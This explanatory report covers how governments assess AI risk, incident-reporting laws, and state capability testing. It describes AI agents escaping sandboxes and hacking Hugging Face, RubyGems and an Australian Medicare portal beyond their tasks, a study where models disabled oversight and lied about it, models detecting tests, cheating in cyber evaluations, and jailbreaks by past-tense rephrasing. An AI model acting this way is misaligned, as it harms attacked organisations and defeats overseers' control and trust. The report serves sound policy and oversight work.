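# How governments judge whether an AI risk is real and present, and what they need to do it

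## What separates a possible AI risk from a present danger

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions or operating a computer. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. The evidence behind warnings about general-purpose models varies enormously. Fraud and sexual imagery made with AI already have documented victims, while the permanent loss of human control over an AI system has never happened, and some experts think it never will. Both are called "AI risks", but a government needs different evidence to judge each.

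The main international survey of that evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). It stems from a mandate that world leaders gave at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. It makes no policy recommendations. It covers work published before December 2025, and events in 2026 have made at least one of its findings out of date.

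### Three terms and one example

Three working definitions help to keep the cases apart. None of them is a legal term.

A *possible risk* is a harm that has a credible path to happening, but nobody has yet observed either the harm or the AI capability it needs. A *demonstrated capability* is something people have seen a model do, in a test or in the world, that is harmful or enables harm. A *present danger* exists when there is now a demonstrated capability, an actor or system able to use it, and defences too weak to stop it, even if nobody has been harmed yet.

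AI-assisted attacks on computer networks have been through all three. According to Bengio and colleagues, when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, leading AI systems could not reliably write working software from a simple prompt. An AI model that could do a hacker's skilled work was then more or less a possible risk. It was easy to describe how the risk could develop, because a network attack follows familiar steps: pick a target, find a weakness in its software, write code that exploits the weakness, and stay inside long enough to steal or destroy something. A program that became good at code might take over some of those steps.

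By 2025, AI systems had demonstrably found flaws in real software. One system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers of a US defence research competition had planted in real software, and Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical memory flaw in a widely used database engine. Both results came from people looking for flaws in order to fix them, so on their own they establish nothing about attackers.

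The evidence about attackers came from elsewhere. Criminal groups and hackers associated with states were using AI in their operations, and underground markets sold ready-made AI tools to people with less skill. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an intruder had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, with humans stepping in only at critical decisions. The weakness of the defences is the hardest of the definition's three parts to establish. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview that the AI news outlet Transformer published at the launch of the survey, the survey's chair said that the ability of AI models to help hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block that use. This is one well-placed expert's judgement, and the survey itself is more reserved, concluding that it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from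 AI.

One kind of AI hacking can also be a present danger while another is still only a possible risk. Bengio and colleagues judged AI very likely to have contributed to the rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), but they found its part in the theft of data and credentials limited and probably secondary to other causes. They knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish without human help. The systems of the time issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. That finding was soon out of date. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that AI agents of both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026. At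 the end of 2025, then, a government could reasonably have called AI-assisted phishing a present danger and a fully autonomous attack a possible risk.

### Why a capability is not yet a danger

Security analysts have a standard way of writing down what a capability lacks before it becomes dangerous, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies it to AI:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

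Threat covers actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weak points in systems and institutions that let a threat through, and consequence is the harm that follows. Because risk is the product of the three, it falls when any one of them falls. The Federation gives polio as an example. The virus still exists, but vaccination campaigns made populations far less vulnerable and cut its spread, so the risk dropped steeply. The risk from ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data for payment, rose because attack tools became easier to get while many important systems stayed poorly protected.

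The Federation offers the formula as a heuristic and warns against reading it as a literal equation. Attackers adapt to defences, defences open new weak points, and the consequences of one attack change the incentives for the next. An official who scores each term separately and multiplies the scores wrongly assumes that the terms are independent.

The formula also includes consequence, or how severe the harm would be, which the phrase "present danger" leaves open. A possible risk can be far more serious than a present danger. The three working terms describe how near a harm is, and a government would be misusing them if it ranked dangers by importance that way.

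Biology shows more clearly than cyberattacks that a capable model is not necessarily a present danger. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Yet anyone who wants a biological weapon must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some experts think these barriers remain serious for a novice. Researchers have tried to measure *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the other means they already have, and their results are mixed. Nobody could say whether the models' demonstrated capability amounted to a present danger, but several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

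An AI system may itself use a capability to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to be met for AI systems to come to operate outside anyone's control. The systems need enough capability to undermine human control. They also need a propensity to use it that way, either because somebody directs them to or because training has left them with goals their developers did not intend. Finally, people must deploy them where they have the access and opportunity to do so. Propensity is the counterpart of a human attacker's intention, but it is harder to investigate because an AI system has no criminal record or known associates. In one laboratory study, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs"; some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it afterwards. The study is good evidence that this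 behaviour is possible, but much weaker evidence about what the same models do when the instruction is worded differently.

### What a government may hold as evidence

In medicine, evidence-based policy often means policy based on randomised trials. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, argues that AI cannot yet meet that standard because the science of evaluating it is too immature. It recommends that policymakers use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and historical cases as well as observed harm. This is reasonable, but governments then need to keep track of which kind of evidence they have, because each kind can be wrong in different ways.

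Theoretical arguments are available earliest. An example is the argument that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to acquire resources and to avoid being switched off. Such an argument can identify a path to harm years before any machine could follow it, but it gives no reliable figure for how likely the harm is. Modelling goes a step further, as analysts extend measured trends or write a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how an actor or an AI system would get from a capability to a harm, and then check which steps are already feasible. The answer depends heavily on the steps they thought of. Historical cases show how earlier technologies and the rules for them developed, but the lessons for AI depend largely on which comparison is chosen. Someone who likens AI to electricity will expect a different future from someone who likens it to a pandemic.

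Laboratory tests are the first evidence about actual models, but the Federation of American Scientists stresses that their scores mislead in both directions. A high score on virology questions does not establish that a model can help someone do harmful work in a laboratory, while a low score can hide a risk that appears only when a motivated user connects the model to other tools. Realistic trials of weapons assistance might also breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and readers have to guess how closely those tasks match the real ones.

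Records of real events, such as incident reports, companies' accounts of how people misuse their models, and data on victims, come closest to what most people mean by proof. Yet Bengio and colleagues write that, although harms from AI-generated content are well documented, systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. Records can also establish that something happened without showing how much of it AI caused. In cybersecurity, for example, a rise in recorded attacks may be due to AI, an unrelated cause, or simply better detection.

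The evidence for AI risks is uneven. Bengio and colleagues call it robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For others, particularly those that depend on future capabilities, it consists of modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Risks do move between these groups. In the Transformer interview, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", a remark based on new findings that included early signs of models deceiving, cheating and recognising when they are being tested. Most of these findings came from experiments and evaluations, so the concerns are no longer purely theoretical but are not yet recorded harms.

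People who agree on these facts can still disagree about the danger because they weigh the kinds of evidence differently. The Federation of American Scientists describes three groups of analysts. Some project forward from test scores, and others rely on labour-market data and the failures of AI in real workplaces. A third group thinks it is a mistake to wait for direct evidence of the most extreme risks, because the harm might come first. More testing will bring the first two groups closer together, but it may do little to change the third group's view, which is about whether to wait for evidence.

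### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) calls this worry about timing the *evidence dilemma*. Capabilities evolve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), which synthesizes others' findings, argues that public bodies cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk, but that speculative claims alone cannot justify broad restrictions.

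Regulators of drugs and chemicals face a similar problem, but AI makes it worse, partly because it changes so fast. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some existing rules attach extra duties to models based on the computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to get better results by using more computing power when a model runs, which makes training compute a poorer guide to what the model can do. Such rules were sensible when written but may no longer cover the right models. Evidence can also go out of date quickly, as when early studies found that AI gave novices little or no help towards biological weapons and newer models soon made those findings obsolete.

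A government can also be uncertain about a fact that a developer already knows, because a few companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how it performed in their own tests. They keep much of this to themselves, in part for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. They also have internal models more capable than any released to the public. Outsiders cannot get round this by building and studying a comparable model, because a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs keep growing at about 3.5 times a year, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

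Other uncertainties remain even for developers. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Nobody can yet show that a frontier model meets such a standard, because researchers often cannot trace why an input produces a particular output, and tests before release cannot anticipate every way the model might fail. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Some models now distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it once was. Because a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, one unforeseen fault could appear in all of them at once. There is no long record of such failures from which to estimate their likelihood.

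### From signal to decision

Three public bodies recur in accounts of how governments deal with AI risk. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the British government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI but has no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates models before and after release. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and its name from autumn 2026 is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models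 under the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

Governments' choice of words can show how they weigh possible risks against demonstrated ones. CAISI describes its work as measuring "demonstrable risks", a phrase that Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* quotes from the centre's published information. On a plain reading, the phrase favours demonstrated capabilities over possible risks, and it leaves open who should watch for harms that no test can yet demonstrate.

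Judging an AI risk can be described as a chain of six steps. It begins with a *signal* that a harm may be possible, such as a strange laboratory result or a company's report of an intrusion. A *test* then establishes whether a model can do what the signal suggests. If it can, analysts work out the *path to harm*: who would use the capability, against what target, and past which defences. They combine this with their other evidence to form a *judgement* of how likely and how severe the harm is, and state how confident they are. The *threshold* is the amount of proof a law or policy requires before the state may step in. Finally, people make the *decision*, for which they must weigh drawbacks and benefits that no test of a model can measure.

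## How a government learns that a risk may exist

The first signal of an AI risk usually comes from inside an AI company, since the companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. A company may volunteer the information or be required by law to report it. Officials can also demand answers, and employees can go to the authorities on their own. Otherwise, a government has to investigate for itself, through its intelligence services or by watching AI systems directly. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of outside organisations. Some governments knew within days, and others only after months.

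### Company disclosures and the Hugging Face intrusion

A company that discloses voluntarily chooses whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. Voluntary disclosure can still work quickly, as it did after the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that block such work in its public products and had confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. Agents built on the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

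Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July, saying that an autonomous agent had carried out the entire attack. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. Outside researchers and employees of OpenAI's competitors then examined the published facts and asked about what was missing: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the models had been under, and how long OpenAI took to notice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. Within six weeks of the announcement, any government could read accounts from the victim, the developer and an outside investigator without special access.

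The European Commission learned of OpenAI's involvement before the public did. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both first told them about their incidents privately, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 30 July, Anthropic had publicly disclosed that its Claude models broke into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error at a testing partner had given the models real internet access in what should have been a simulation, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

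Hugging Face had gone public before OpenAI did, however, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. An incident that no victim has announced is a better test of voluntary disclosure. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports one such case, in which OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. This became public only when independent security researchers revealed it in September. OpenAI says that its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

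A company also cannot disclose what it has not noticed. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told journalists in Lisbon in November that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

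### Mandatory incident reports

Under a reporting law, a company can't choose whether to report the incidents the law covers. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

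| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The state |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident": death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model, or after loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; or deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The same definition as California's |
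| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |

The New York deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced when she signed the act in December 2025. In both states, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly can report later.

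What triggers a report probably matters more than the deadline for filing it. Three of the four kinds of incident in the American definition, which Illinois's SB 315 also uses, require that someone has already been harmed. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. A state that relied on these three kinds would mostly receive reports of events already in the news.

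Only the fourth kind can give a warning before anyone is hurt, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion met its conditions. First, the model must have deceived its developer to get round the developer's controls. The agents did bypass their restrictions, but they may simply have tried every way to solve the task, without hiding anything. The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. It arguably did, since OpenAI was testing hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to show for a break-in that injured nobody and cost little. Often only an investigation could establish whether these conditions hold, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation.

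The incident reports a government receives may contain very little. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, but the Office of Emergency Services must review only developers' reports. The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the reports are exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) explains. The public scrutiny that helped after the Hugging Face intrusion would therefore be missing unless somebody published the facts separately.

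Another provision of SB 53 may be more useful for early warning. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the same office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Officials can then learn something about models that nobody outside the company can use. But the requirement covers only the assessments a developer makes, and Arnold and Llerena warn that where a law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

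The EU definition covers serious harm to property with no billion-dollar minimum, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that many of its terms are vague or undefined. OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems or about a German-language website that its agents had turned into an improvised message board. Euractiv infers that the company interprets "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act may allow because it does not make clear how serious an incident must be. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier and less risky by publishing a template and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident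 reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Arnold and Llerena would require a report when a company has information likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capability in biology or hacking, or a security failure. In urgent cases, they suggest that the company send a brief notice first and a full account once it has dealt with the problem. Less severe events could go into periodic reports. A broader requirement would produce many more reports. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, and an office that received every such notice would need staff who could pick out the few that matter.

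### Requests for information

When officials already suspect a risk, the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and other information from providers of general-purpose models. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. This power became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

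The Commission used it within the month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August, so the earlier date is more likely right. The requests went to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Some concerned copyright and training data. The safety questions covered security, testing by independent experts, and monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission has not named the companies that received these questions.

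It is doubtful that these first requests were binding, although commentators have described them that way. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests in general as legally binding, but it also explains that for some AI systems a company must answer only if the request is made by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. It is unclear whether the same distinction applies to the August letters, but the companies did reply to them.

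The August questions were about general practice, but later ones were more pointed. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their systems. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the extra round was needed because the incident reports her staff had received gave them no overall picture.

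The answers reached Brussels on 24 November, according to KultureGeek, four months after OpenAI had publicly admitted the Hugging Face intrusion. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could end in fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. The companies could argue that the Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. But the Act also requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise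 from developing them.

Requests for information can reveal facts that companies have no duty to report, and they let officials ask every company the same questions. But they are slow, and officials first have to know what to ask about. In June, for example, nobody in Brussels could have known to ask about RubyGems.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

An employee may know about a danger that the company has noticed but not disclosed. SB 53 bars frontier developers from preventing covered employees from reporting certain concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate, and from retaliating against those who do. The act protects disclosures that the company has violated it, or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must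 also provide an anonymous internal channel. In Europe, the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, alongside a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler.

Whistleblowing has no deadline, because it is voluntary. Employees can pass on doubts and internal disagreements that would never appear in a formal report, but officials may struggle to check these claims without access to the company's records. The California protection also fits ordinary incidents poorly. For example, an engineer who knew that an AI agent had read non-public statistics on a government website would have trouble connecting this to a danger of fifty deaths.

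Intelligence agencies rely mainly on information they collect themselves, so they can investigate groups that reporting laws don't reach, such as foreign developers or hostile groups that use AI in their operations. But they mostly track what people and states intend to do, so they can miss early signs of a risk that nobody intended. For example, if an AI agent breaks into a computer while trying to finish a research task, there is no hostile sponsor to watch. What the agencies find is usually secret, so outside scientists cannot check it.

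Agencies also depend on other offices to pass on what they hear. Arnold and Llerena expect the US federal government to take the lead whenever an AI incident involves national security, because states often lack the resources and expertise. But some state laws restrict what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, which are the documents most likely to interest a national security official.

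### Monitoring by the state itself

In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that traditional governance could not keep up with the pace of AI. They wrote that governments should invest in measuring the capabilities and effects of AI systems, systematically and over time, instead of depending on others for this knowledge. They expected this to help governments steer the technology towards useful ends and to give early warning of harmful systems or strategically important new capabilities.

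Parts of this now exist. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, were both set up after the proposal and examine the capabilities of individual models. The EU AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In November 2026 it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it was setting up secure environments to test the most advanced models itself.

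Continuous and independent measurement is further off. Three civil society organisations complained in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Even with verified test results, the Australian government would not have learned that an agent had been inside one of its websites.

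### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

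Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces how the news reached the Australian government, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, about 54 days after it happened, during a retrospective review of its agents' activity that followed the Hugging Face affair. It first wrote to someone in Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the message the next afternoon, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

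OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The hearing took testimony but made no findings. Kwon said the company had held back from notifying people because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to notify them with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no comparable Australian case.

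A reporting duty would have shortened the 29 days if it had covered the incident. Had the reporting period started on 12 August, a 15-day limit like California's would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. But California's definition would almost certainly not have covered the breach, since nobody was hurt and the link to a catastrophe is remote. A formal request might also have helped. After OpenAI's admission on 21 July, a government with the power to demand answers could have asked whether the company's agents had entered any system in its country, and kept asking while the review went on. An OpenAI employee could have reported the breach in August, but only after the company's review had found it.

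None of these would have shortened the first 54 days, when neither OpenAI nor Services Australia seems to have known that anything had happened. Someone had to notice the agent at work. Hugging Face noticed its intruder but Services Australia did not, so one remedy is better detection on government networks. Kwon recommended that Australian organisations invest more in it. OpenAI, as the company responsible, has an interest in saying so, but the advice is probably sound. Another remedy is for developers to monitor their agents as they run. Kwon said OpenAI now does this during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet, and the company was able to warn the state of New South Wales of a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is OpenAI's own account, but it describes a large improvement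 since June.

The Australian government has set up a taskforce and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The reports would also need to go somewhere better than a general inbox. Australia already had an AI Safety Institute when the email arrived, but there was no step in the process for forwarding it there.

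## How state evaluators test what a model can do

After a signal that an AI system may be dangerous, officials need to find out what it can do. They usually run a *capability evaluation*, a structured test in which someone sets the model a task. UK AISI has tested the hacking ability of models since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short hacking puzzles and now runs simulated attacks on whole networks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It needed harder tests because the models kept improving. Two years before that evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

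One of the simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, became the first model to complete it.

### Access to the model

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so UK AISI depends on voluntary agreements with companies to test their models before release. It was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

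Evaluators can lose access that developers grant voluntarily. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was finished. UK AISI wrote in a letter published that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not name them all. Open-weight models are easier to obtain because their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download.

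Evaluators also have to decide which models to test, and when. In 2024 UK AISI said it concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model, so testing just before release may now be too late for some purposes.

Test results also depend on which version of a model evaluators receive. Public versions of frontier models usually come with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. As a trusted partner, UK AISI can switch these off so that a refusal does not hide an ability, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). It tests the safeguards separately. Its red team, a group that acts as an attacker, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. A government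 needs both kinds of test to know what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards and how hard it is to get past them.

### Task and elicitation

Many tests of hacking ability use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview has since succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each challenge, however, tests a specific skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that they lack realism and poorly represent defenders' monitoring. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

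In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to explore the network, exploit weak points, steal passwords and other credentials, move from machine to machine, work out how unfamiliar software functions, and secure further access (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, must be done in order, so a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps, even if it would have been good at them.

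*Elicitation* is testers' use of tools, prompts and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to software, often called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model can then base its next command on them. For The Last Ones, the model also had Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The record of a long attack can exceed what a model can process at once, so the software condenses it along the way.

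A model's score depends heavily on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for each run. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so its score partly reflects the limit. In a later study, UK AISI found that raising the caps on computing changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Two evaluators with different computing limits can therefore correctly report different abilities for the same model.

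### Runs, scores and human experts

UK AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at a 32-step attack, since the same model may take a different route each time. It completed the whole attack in three attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The average is useful because a model that repeatedly fails at step 31 is much more worrying than one that fails at step 2, although neither finishes.

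In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had nearly completed the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

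Counting completed attacks doesn't show how the agent completed them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor has pointed out that scoring only an agent's final answer hides serious errors made along the way. In The Last Ones, a clumsy attack that would have set off every alarm in a real company earned the same score as a stealthy one. An agent may also reach the answer without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the transcripts of what agents did, which is slow when a run contains millions of tokens. UK AISI has released a tool, Transect, that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation of it against the transcript.

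Evaluators compare the model with people to make its score meaningful to officials. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take humans 20 hours. Its figures for shorter tasks are somewhat firmer because it timed human experts on over a third of them, and it used expert estimates for the rest. It uses these figures to calculate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a given reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% chance of success at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

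In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. But the measurements become unreliable for the longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or longer, few people have been timed on them, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. A time horizon also describes a model working alone, so it does not measure how much the model would help a human attacker.

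The last stage is the report. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems without human help, once it had access to the network. UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulation had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered security alerts.

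### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten runs suggest a success rate of 30%, but so few runs leave the true rate very uncertain. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance of success, the 95% interval extends from about 7% to about 65%. Three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the lower limit, and three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time if it were at the upper limit. The same calculation gives the following intervals for the main published results.

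| Model | Simulation | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the earlier version, but chance could explain the difference. Randomly assigning the nine successes among the twenty runs would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The improvement is still probably real, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had finished before.

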